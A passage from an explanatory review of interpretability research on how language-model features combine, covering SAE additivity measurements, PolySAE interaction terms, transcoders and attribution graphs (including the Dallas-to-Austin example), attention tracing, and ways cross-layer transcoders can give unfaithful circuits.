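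An interaction of 3 in a score of 5 thus becomes a residual of only 15%. Even a pure AND, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, has a SAR₁ of only one third, because each feature raises the score on average and a first-order formula captures that average effect. The residual also depends on how often features are kept. If each feature has a 90% chance of being kept, the 15% falls to about 3%. A low SAR₁ means that adding up separate effects predicts most of the variation under a particular removal scheme, but interactions can still be large.

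The main experiments cover three models and six tasks: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying who received something and comparing two numbers. The table gives the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts, followed by the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores for the first-order formula and then the pairwise formula. The correlations are calculated on subsets held out from the fit and averaged over 150 prompts. A correlation of 1 means the formula puts all the subsets in the right order.

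| Task | SAR₁, Gemma-3 4B | SAR₁, Mistral-7B | SAR₁, Llama-3.1 8B | Rank correlation, Gemma | Rank correlation, Mistral | Rank correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.986 → 0.997 | 0.991 → 0.999 | 0.983 → 0.996 |
| Verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.988 → 0.997 | 0.975 → 0.997 | 0.969 → 0.996 |
| Pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% | 0.969 → 0.996 | 0.965 → 0.996 | 0.961 → 0.994 |
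| Fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 0.985 → 0.996 | 0.983 → 0.997 | 0.967 → 0.993 |
| Recipient | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 0.975 → 0.996 | 0.993 → 0.999 | 0.981 → 0.997 |
| Number comparison | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.974 → 0.989 | 0.990 → 0.998 | 0.973 → 0.994 |

The pairwise formula ranked subsets better in all 18 settings, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Having more numbers to adjust does not alone explain the improvement, because the formula did worse in every setting when Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. On number comparison, pairs reduced the median residual from 5.6% to 1.5% in Llama but only from 2.1% to 1.5% in Gemma. The rankings are more trustworthy than the residuals for the pairwise formula, which still changed by about 21% when the number of subsets used to fit it rose from 224 to 256.

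### Is the additivity due to the features?

Ma and colleagues tested whether any way of dividing the activation would look nearly additive by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same sum. SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 settings, though the gap varied. In Mistral, the values were 2.2% for SAE features and 12.0% for the mixtures on verb agreement, but 6.5% and 6.6% on number comparison. The SAE's directions therefore usually suit the model's later computation better than arbitrary ones.

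Part of the additivity has other causes. Small changes to the input of a smooth function have nearly additive effects, and SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings when the researchers removed only half of each contribution. The layers in the table also come from the later part of each network, where features have little remaining computation in which to interact. At the earliest layers sampled, single features left between 11% and 28% of the variance unexplained on copying, facts and recipients. The unexplained share was lower at the late layer than at the early one in eight of nine comparisons, and random rotations showed the same trend. The exception was copying in Llama, where the unexplained share rose from 20% to 26%.

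The method changes only one token, so it cannot measure interactions between features at different tokens, such as those attention computes when matching a query with a key. Sixteen features are also a small part of a typical activation. In Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ for number comparison rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20.

Interactions matter much more when researchers add features to steer a model. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over different layers, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of them. Moving from the first-order to the pairwise formula reduced the unexplained variance from 64% to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Within individual subjects, however, the pairwise formula ranked combinations worse in four of 14, including law and mathematics. Measuring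 accuracy could itself create some of the interactions, because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another. Even so, testing each direction alone would have given a poor idea of how combining them would affect accuracy.

A better reconstruction does not guarantee better predictions of joint effects. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, prompts with a higher SAR₁ tended to have more errors in predicting whether removing features would raise or lower the score. The SAE's reconstruction error showed no such relationship.

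### Putting interactions into the dictionary

In a standard SAE, each active feature adds the same direction to the reconstruction whatever else is active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but give the decoder terms for pairs and triples:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k c_{ijk}$$

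The vector $b_{ij}$ is a direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $c_{ijk}$ is a direction that appears only when features $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all active. The numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the weights of the pairwise and three-way terms. If both weights are zero, the model reduces to a standard SAE.

Koromilas and colleagues' main example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the sum of stars and coffee. In a toy version, *star* contributes (1, 0, 0), *coffee* contributes (0, 1, 0), and the pair adds (0, 0, 1) only when both are active. "Starbucks" therefore gives (1, 1, 1), where the third entry represents the brand. A standard SAE would need a separate *Starbucks* feature to produce the third entry. In GPT-2, they found that *star* and *coffee* were both active on "Starbucks" and had a strong learned interaction, while the standard SAE's active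 feature on that word was one for companies like Apple and Google.

A separate vector for every pair would be impossibly expensive, so the decoder uses a low-rank factorisation. In the GPT-2 version, each feature has a list $u_i$ of 64 numbers, and

$$b_{ij} = C(u_i * u_j)$$

where $*$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and the matrix $C$ turns the result into a direction in activation space. Triples multiply three lists and use another matrix. All of this makes the SAE only about 3% larger. It also forces pairs to share structure. If *coffee* and *tea* had similar lists, *star* with *tea* would produce nearly the same extra direction as *star* with *coffee*. This is closer to a rule than a table of unrelated entries would be, though the sharing comes from the design and need not match how the model combines features.

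Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs on four language models with three kinds of sparsity constraint. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs. In classification tasks that used one feature at a time, F1 was higher for all 12 combinations of model and constraint, by about 8 points on average. The average gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 but only 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. When classifiers could use five features, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points, based on the reported figures, and the standard SAE did better in one configuration on Gemma-2-2B.

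Those classifiers use the features' strengths but not the interaction terms. The gain therefore suggests, as the researchers propose, that individual features become cleaner when another part of the decoder can account for combinations. It is only indirect evidence that the language model uses the learned interactions.

They also tested whether the interactions merely reflect which features tend to be active together. For each pair of features in GPT-2, they compared the length of the learned interaction vector with the number of tokens on which both features were active, and found a correlation of 0.06. The covariance between a standard SAE's features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. Covariance itself measures how features vary together, which makes this contrast less informative than it looks. The low correlation does rule out the possibility that the decoder has just learned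 a table of frequent pairs, but random interaction weights would also be uncorrelated with co-occurrence.

Other evidence suggests, but does not show, that the interactions are meaningful. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs by how well the texts that activated both features matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. That figure would be easier to judge alongside the rate for randomly paired features. In a steering test, adding the directions for *Canada* and *oil* led GPT-2 to name the Keystone XL pipeline, and PolySAE's directions beat the standard SAE's on 21 of 27 concepts. However, the steering used only the two features' own directions, without $b_{ij}$, so this test also measured the effect of the features rather than their interaction.

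*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reconstructs the products of an activation's entries instead of the activation itself.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B together with a second component that takes the SAE's features as input and adds linear and pairwise corrections to the reconstruction. Training the two jointly reduced reconstruction error by 41.3%, while training them in sequence reduced it by 23%. In the sequential case, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the pairwise part 4.5%, so most of that 23% evidently came from a more flexible linear decoder.

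Claflin also varied texts along two dimensions, formal or casual and emotional or neutral, and selected the most sensitive feature of the pairwise component. Changing its strength had effects on the logits of formal and emotional words that were not additive across the two dimensions (p = 0.027). The design is sensible, but the result concerns only one of 7,500 features. The texts that most activated such features contained mainly words like "that" and closing brackets, so he could not say what the features represented.

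### What mostly additive results could mean

In every setting in the table, single features explain more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. Language models could still combine features in complex ways that the dictionary hides. Suppose the score is 5 for a blue square, 1 for anything else that is blue or square, and 0 for everything else. If an SAE has separate *blue* and *square* features, their interaction is 3. If it has absorbed both into one *blue square* feature, removing that feature takes the score from 5 to 0, and a first-order formula fits perfectly even though the model is the same.

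SAEs do learn features of this kind. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that an SAE can divide a concept such as colour among several features that add nearly the same direction but respond in different contexts, so that each in effect represents *colour and context*. In one such pair, one feature was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. The encoder applies the context condition, so removing features does not reveal it. Comparing the features with random rotations would not expose the problem either, because a *blue square* feature would also look more additive than random mixtures.

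The tasks might also need little composition at the point where effects are measured. By a late layer, a model may have already computed that the subject is singular, so that this feature only has to add to the score of "sings". Copying a name may not require much more than this kind of addition at any layer.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing the dictionary while keeping the model, layer and prompts fixed. They could measure SAR₁ with SAEs of several sizes, or split composite features into their parts before measuring it. If the residual rose as the features became simpler, that would mean the original dictionary had obscured interactions.

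Researchers could test the role of the task by using one that no first-order formula can solve, such as judging whether two statements agree. If the score is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, SAR₁ is 100%. A low residual on such a task would mean that the model had combined the features before the layer being measured or that the SAE had merged them. Repeating the test at earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations. The case for simple composition would be strong only if the residual stayed low with simple features, at early layers and on tasks that depend on combinations. The residuals of 11% to 28% at early layers already count against the idea that features merely add up throughout the network.

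### Too many combinations to list

A dictionary of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples and $2^n$ subsets. The PolySAE dictionaries have 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. The 34 million features of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet form nearly 600 trillion pairs. Counting only the features active on one token at one layer greatly reduces these numbers, but 300 active features still form 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples.

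Nobody can test every combination of features one by one, so any workable method must assume that most interactions are negligible. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves few features (low degree). They also assume hierarchy, meaning that if three features interact strongly, some pairs among them do too. This reduces the computation further, because a search can start with small combinations and build on them.

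They tested these assumptions on words, sentences and image patches in the input, not on SAE features. Their method hides random parts of the input, records the model's output, fits decision trees to the results and extracts the interactions from the trees. On tasks involving film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms were enough to match the predictions of the full set of trees. More than 80% of the smaller combinations formed by dropping one element from an important combination were also important.

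Such sparsity greatly reduces the number of model runs needed. For 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, Butler and colleagues count 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. *SPEX* (2025), an earlier method that does not use hierarchy, needs about 20,000 runs, and Butler and colleagues' method needs about a tenth as many. But the assumption of hierarchy can fail. Whether two statements agree can't be detected from either statement alone, so a search that builds up from single features could miss it. An AND of five inputs also takes 32 terms in the mathematical form these methods use, so the 200 terms do not correspond to 200 rules.

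Of the roughly 50 million pairs of SAE features that Koromilas and colleagues considered in GPT-2, 292,361 (about 0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction. That is sparse, but it is still about 18 interactions for every feature in the dictionary. The low-rank factorisation could also shorten the description, since all these pairs depend on the same 64 components, but only if people could interpret those components. So far, the researchers have interpreted particular pairs rather than the components.

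A grammar also requires the same interactions to recur across inputs. Butler and colleagues find their terms, about 200 of them, separately for each input. If each new text required 200 different terms, every explanation would be short, but the complete list would keep growing with the amount of text, as a list of sentences does.

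## Tracing how features produce one another on a single input

An interaction between two features shows that a model combines them, but not in which layer or through which other features. To find those steps, researchers have to trace the computation through the network. The most developed method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

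### From autoencoders to transcoders

Marks and colleagues took an early step with sparse feature circuits, which connect SAE features at different points in a model. Since an SAE doesn't rebuild an activation perfectly, the circuit also needs a unit for whatever is left over. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the activation as

$$a = \sum_i x_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In the diagram, $\varepsilon$ becomes an error node, which can affect later features but has no label.

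Connecting the features is harder because there is often an MLP between one SAE and the next, and its nonlinearity can make a feature's effect depend on what else is active. Researchers can estimate the effect from a slope, which is how fast the later feature changes when the earlier one changes slightly. But in the network where C equals ReLU(A + B − 1), the connection from A to C has no fixed strength, because the slope with respect to A is 1 when both A and B are active and 0 when neither is.

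A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output $y$ from the MLP's input $x$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are feature $i$'s encoder and decoder vectors. The nonlinearity is now inside the features, so everything between one transcoder's output and the next one's input can be nearly linear. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

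With a separate transcoder for each layer, graphs can contain long chains of near-copies, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which one path ran through seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. They therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one:

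$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Using separate decoders reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in the first layer. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

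Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They call a model with the transcoder substituted for all its MLPs a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

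A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to how the original model handles any given prompt. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors as fixed quantities and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the researchers added back whatever it got wrong.

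### How to calculate an edge

Suppose a source feature has strength $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a target feature in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$. The source adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. The target's transcoder then takes the inner product of the stream with $e_t$. Because the stream is a sum, this inner product splits into one term for each thing that went into it, and the source's term is

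$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The number $d_s \cdot e_t$ is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on the transcoder, so it is the same for every prompt, while the source's strength $a_s$ varies. For example, if $d_s$ is (0.5, 0.2) and $e_t$ is (1, 0), the virtual weight is 0.5, and the edge is 2 when $a_s$ is 4. In a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all layers before the target's.

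Two operations in a transformer would spoil this simple sum. Normalisation rescales the stream before each module by an amount that depends on the whole stream. Attention moves information between tokens in proportions that themselves depend on which features are active. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the scaling factors and the attention patterns, and hold both constant. An attention head then only multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix $M$ and a fixed number $\alpha$, so a source at another token contributes

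$$a_s\, \alpha\, (M d_s) \cdot e_t$$

The full edge adds up every such path from source to target, including those that go through several heads in succession. The edges into a feature then account for its entire input:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes edges from the prompt's tokens and from error nodes. If $h_t$ is above the feature's threshold, the feature's strength equals $h_t$; otherwise it is zero. These thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, so any interaction between features in the local replacement model must come from them.

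### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to find out which.

They sorted the active features by hand into groups with similar roles. Some groups represent something in the prompt, such as "Dallas" or "capital". Others, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin", push the model towards certain answers. The table shows a simplified graph with one feature per group. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

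| Source | Source strength | Target | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | Texas | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| capital | 3 | say a capital | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Texas | 2 | say Austin | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| say a capital | 1.5 | say Austin | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dallas | 4 | say Austin | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The input to "say Austin" is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.9. *Dallas* contributes 1.6 through *Texas* and 0.4 directly, so four-fifths of its influence follows the two-step route. In the real graph, Lindsey and colleagues likewise found both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

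The edges alone don't show whether "say Austin" needs both *Texas* and "say a capital", because the graph would have the same edges either way. With a threshold of 2.5, it needs both, because removing either one lowers its input to 1.3 or 2.0. With a threshold of 1, it would stay active without either one of them.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features in the original model, one group at a time, to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

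They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these results were almost certain to come out as predicted, because an edge measures the direct effect of one feature on another with attention held fixed, and the researchers also held attention fixed in the experiments. Lowering "Dallas" therefore almost has to lower "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects further along the chain as the real test. The swap is the best evidence by that standard, because the method didn't guarantee that the model would give the capital of California rather than, say, its largest city. It suggests that the later steps can work with more than one state. They may work best with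 US states, though, since some replacements that weren't US states had to be much stronger to change the answer.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the approximate size of the sum along some paths and its last digit along another. The last-digit path includes a feature that represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5.

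The model needs such intermediate features because of how each feature adds up its inputs. Imagine a feature that took its input directly from the two numbers and was active whenever they summed to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the feature above its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must too, although those sums are 4 and 6, not 5. No feature can therefore recognise sums in general in a single step. Two steps are enough if the first recognises particular pairs of numbers and the second groups the pairs that have the same sum.

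When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph separates the paths correctly but does not predict every answer.

### What the graphs leave out

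Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

One reason is that the transcoders miss a good deal of the model's computation. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On one prompt for the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace only 37%. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph didn't show what had led the model to refuse.

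Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that influence the output least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. They measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than errors or deleted nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, 236 nodes gave a score of 0.87, 55 nodes gave 0.70 and 27 nodes gave 0.58. The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group features by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain.

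The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress the features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, a researcher has to know what switched off these "can't answer" features, but a standard graph doesn't include them.

Freezing attention causes the most basic gap. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it shows that the model copied the name, but not why it took information from that token instead of another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified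 1945 as correct.

### Why the model moved the information

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score, which determines how much information it moves from one to the other. If $x_q$ is the vector of the token that receives the information (the query) and $x_k$ that of the token that supplies it (the key), the score is $x_q^\top W x_k$ for a fixed matrix $W$. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features gives

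$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(v_i^\top W v_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features $i$ and $j$ on the query and key tokens, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors.

Each term in the sum is a pure interaction between two features, because it is zero unless both are active. If a query feature has strength 3, a key feature has strength 2 and $v_i^\top W v_j$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Ma and colleagues' tests couldn't detect interactions of this kind. But with 100 active features on each token, one head's score has 10,000 terms, so researchers look at the largest.

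Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. But this makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and linearity was the main reason for using transcoders.

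For the text about Aunt Sally, they found that the relevant heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the key-side features for such names on "Sally", changing only the attention scores of the most important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced other typical names for an aunt. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and moving those features to another option could change the model's choice. Error nodes hid much of how the model had identified the correct answer.

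Their most interesting example for composition is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads had higher scores when the colour in the question matched the colour of a banana, and another set had higher scores when the two conflicted. *Yellow* paired with *banana* raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and *red* did the reverse. When the researchers replaced *yellow* with *red* in only the query-side input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had instead expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question.

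Adding separate effects together could not produce this behaviour in general, because whether *yellow* supports "Yes" depends on the object. The same heads also seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". If this holds more widely, the heads apply one operation, checking whether two things fit, to different kinds of content. That would be one of the most rule-like findings in this area, but Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and don't know which kinds of properties the heads can check.

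The method explains a head's scores but not fully where its attention goes. A token receives more attention if its own score rises or if the scores of competing tokens fall, and researchers still have to look by hand for influences that lower the competing scores.

A later approach replaces attention as well as the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a system from the OpenMOSS group that combines transcoders with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which breaks attention into its own sparse features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can now generate the combined graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. Attention features appear as nodes, each with a list of the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, so the graph shows what information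 attention moved and why. The announcement gives no measure of how accurate the graphs are.

### Shortcuts the model does not take

More complete graphs would still describe a replacement model, which can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder has to imitate a computation, and different computations can give the same results on all the data used to train it.

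Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input, which it can do with two features per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these features. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The layer's own method needs three active features for $p$, but a single feature can produce the same output. For example, a feature with strength ReLU($x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$) has strength 1 on $p$, and its decoder vector can be $p$. Using this feature lowers the sparsity penalty without increasing the error. The transcoder learned a feature for $p$, and the three ordinary features changed so that they were no longer active on $p$.

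The incentive resembles the one behind absorption, but the result is a false account of the computation. Suppose only the special feature is active near $p$, and the third number falls from 1 to 0.9. The layer returns 0.9 for that number and still returns 1 for the first two, but the special feature's strength falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three. Someone who traced the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer's first output depends on its third input.

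Olah suggests penalising such differences directly. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and one can add to the training loss the term

$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder}\|^2$$

In the toy example, this removed the special feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

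*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, describes a more damaging shortcut, one that removes whole steps. Its test network has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

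Exactly one of the first two neurons equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both equal 0 otherwise. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and contributed that answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show a single step from the inputs to the answer, even though cutting the connection between the layers in the network itself destroys the answer.

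The sparsity penalty encourages the model to use one feature across several layers, because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature of strength 1 that contributes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. Across nine layers, the shared feature's joined length is 3, while nine separate features would total 9. The actual penalty also levels off for large values, which favors sharing even more.

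A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore activate fewer features by having one early feature for Dallas and capitals produce both the *Texas* representation and the later push towards "Austin". The model would then appear in the graph to have memorised the answer, even if it had reasoned in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two-step reasoning despite this bias, so the bias does little to undermine their Dallas result. It gives much more reason to doubt graphs in which an intermediate step is missing.

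Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders found general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" in the real licence and words like "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, so the completion looked like pure memorisation. The suppression results favour the explanation from separate transcoders, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and separate transcoders could also introduce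 steps that the model does not take.

Olah partly defends transcoders by pointing out that they have to match the model's internal state after every layer, which leaves less room for a different method. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably running the same algorithm. Cross-layer features weaken this defence, because a single early feature can help match many later states. A better defence of cross-layer transcoders may be that the toy problem is so small. A transcoder can easily store a table of 16 inputs, but it could not list every sentence, so it may have to keep more of the intermediate steps when the model processes language.

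Tests by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that graphs are more reliable over short distances, so a graph may be right about most individual links and still wrong about a long chain of them. Across 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

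### Comparison with a known mechanism

Researchers can also check the method on a task they already partly understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2. The resulting replacement model matched GPT-2 on 59% of tokens.

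The graph for 1711 picked out sensible features, many of them active just before the larger numbers in a series. Goodfire then measured how those features affected the answer for about 100 other starting years. The most influential one promoted large numbers, especially above 60, but with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Any of these features could be mistaken for "greater than" on the 1711 prompt, and the difference was visible only on the other prompts. The neurons had shown a much clearer comparison between the two years.

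An attribution graph shows which features combined on one input and in what order, but many general mechanisms could produce the same graph. The Dallas graph would look the same whether the model had one way of finding the capital of any state or 50 unrelated ones, and the swap with California rules out only some of these possibilities. The features may also change from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They describe their graphs as valid only locally, and regard units and connections that hold across all inputs as the goal of the field. The virtual weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, but many of the largest connect features that never seem to be active together.

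## Finding rules in the weights that hold across inputs

A general rule for how a model combines features must apply to new prompts, as a grammar applies to new sentences. An attribution graph covers one prompt and holds attention fixed. The weights and the nonlinear functions between them stay the same across prompts, so a general rule would have to be found in them. Researchers have looked for such rules by reading the connections between features they had already found, splitting the weights into simpler pieces, and training new models whose weights are easier to read.

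### Interference weights

One might hope to read a table of all the virtual weights between features as a book of rules. Superposition gets in the way. Suppose a model needs three connections: *France* should activate "say Paris", *Japan* should activate "say Tokyo" and *Egypt* should activate "say Cairo". The ideal table has a 1 for each of these and a 0 for the other six combinations. If the residual stream has only two dimensions, however, three directions can't all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, and the table becomes

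$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The six entries of −0.5 arise because the features share too few dimensions, and they don't represent facts about countries. They have no effect on the output when only one country is active, because ReLU turns negative inputs into zero. If *France* and *Japan* are both active, "say Paris" and "say Tokyo" each receive only 0.5. With more features, some of the unwanted entries are positive and look just like rules.

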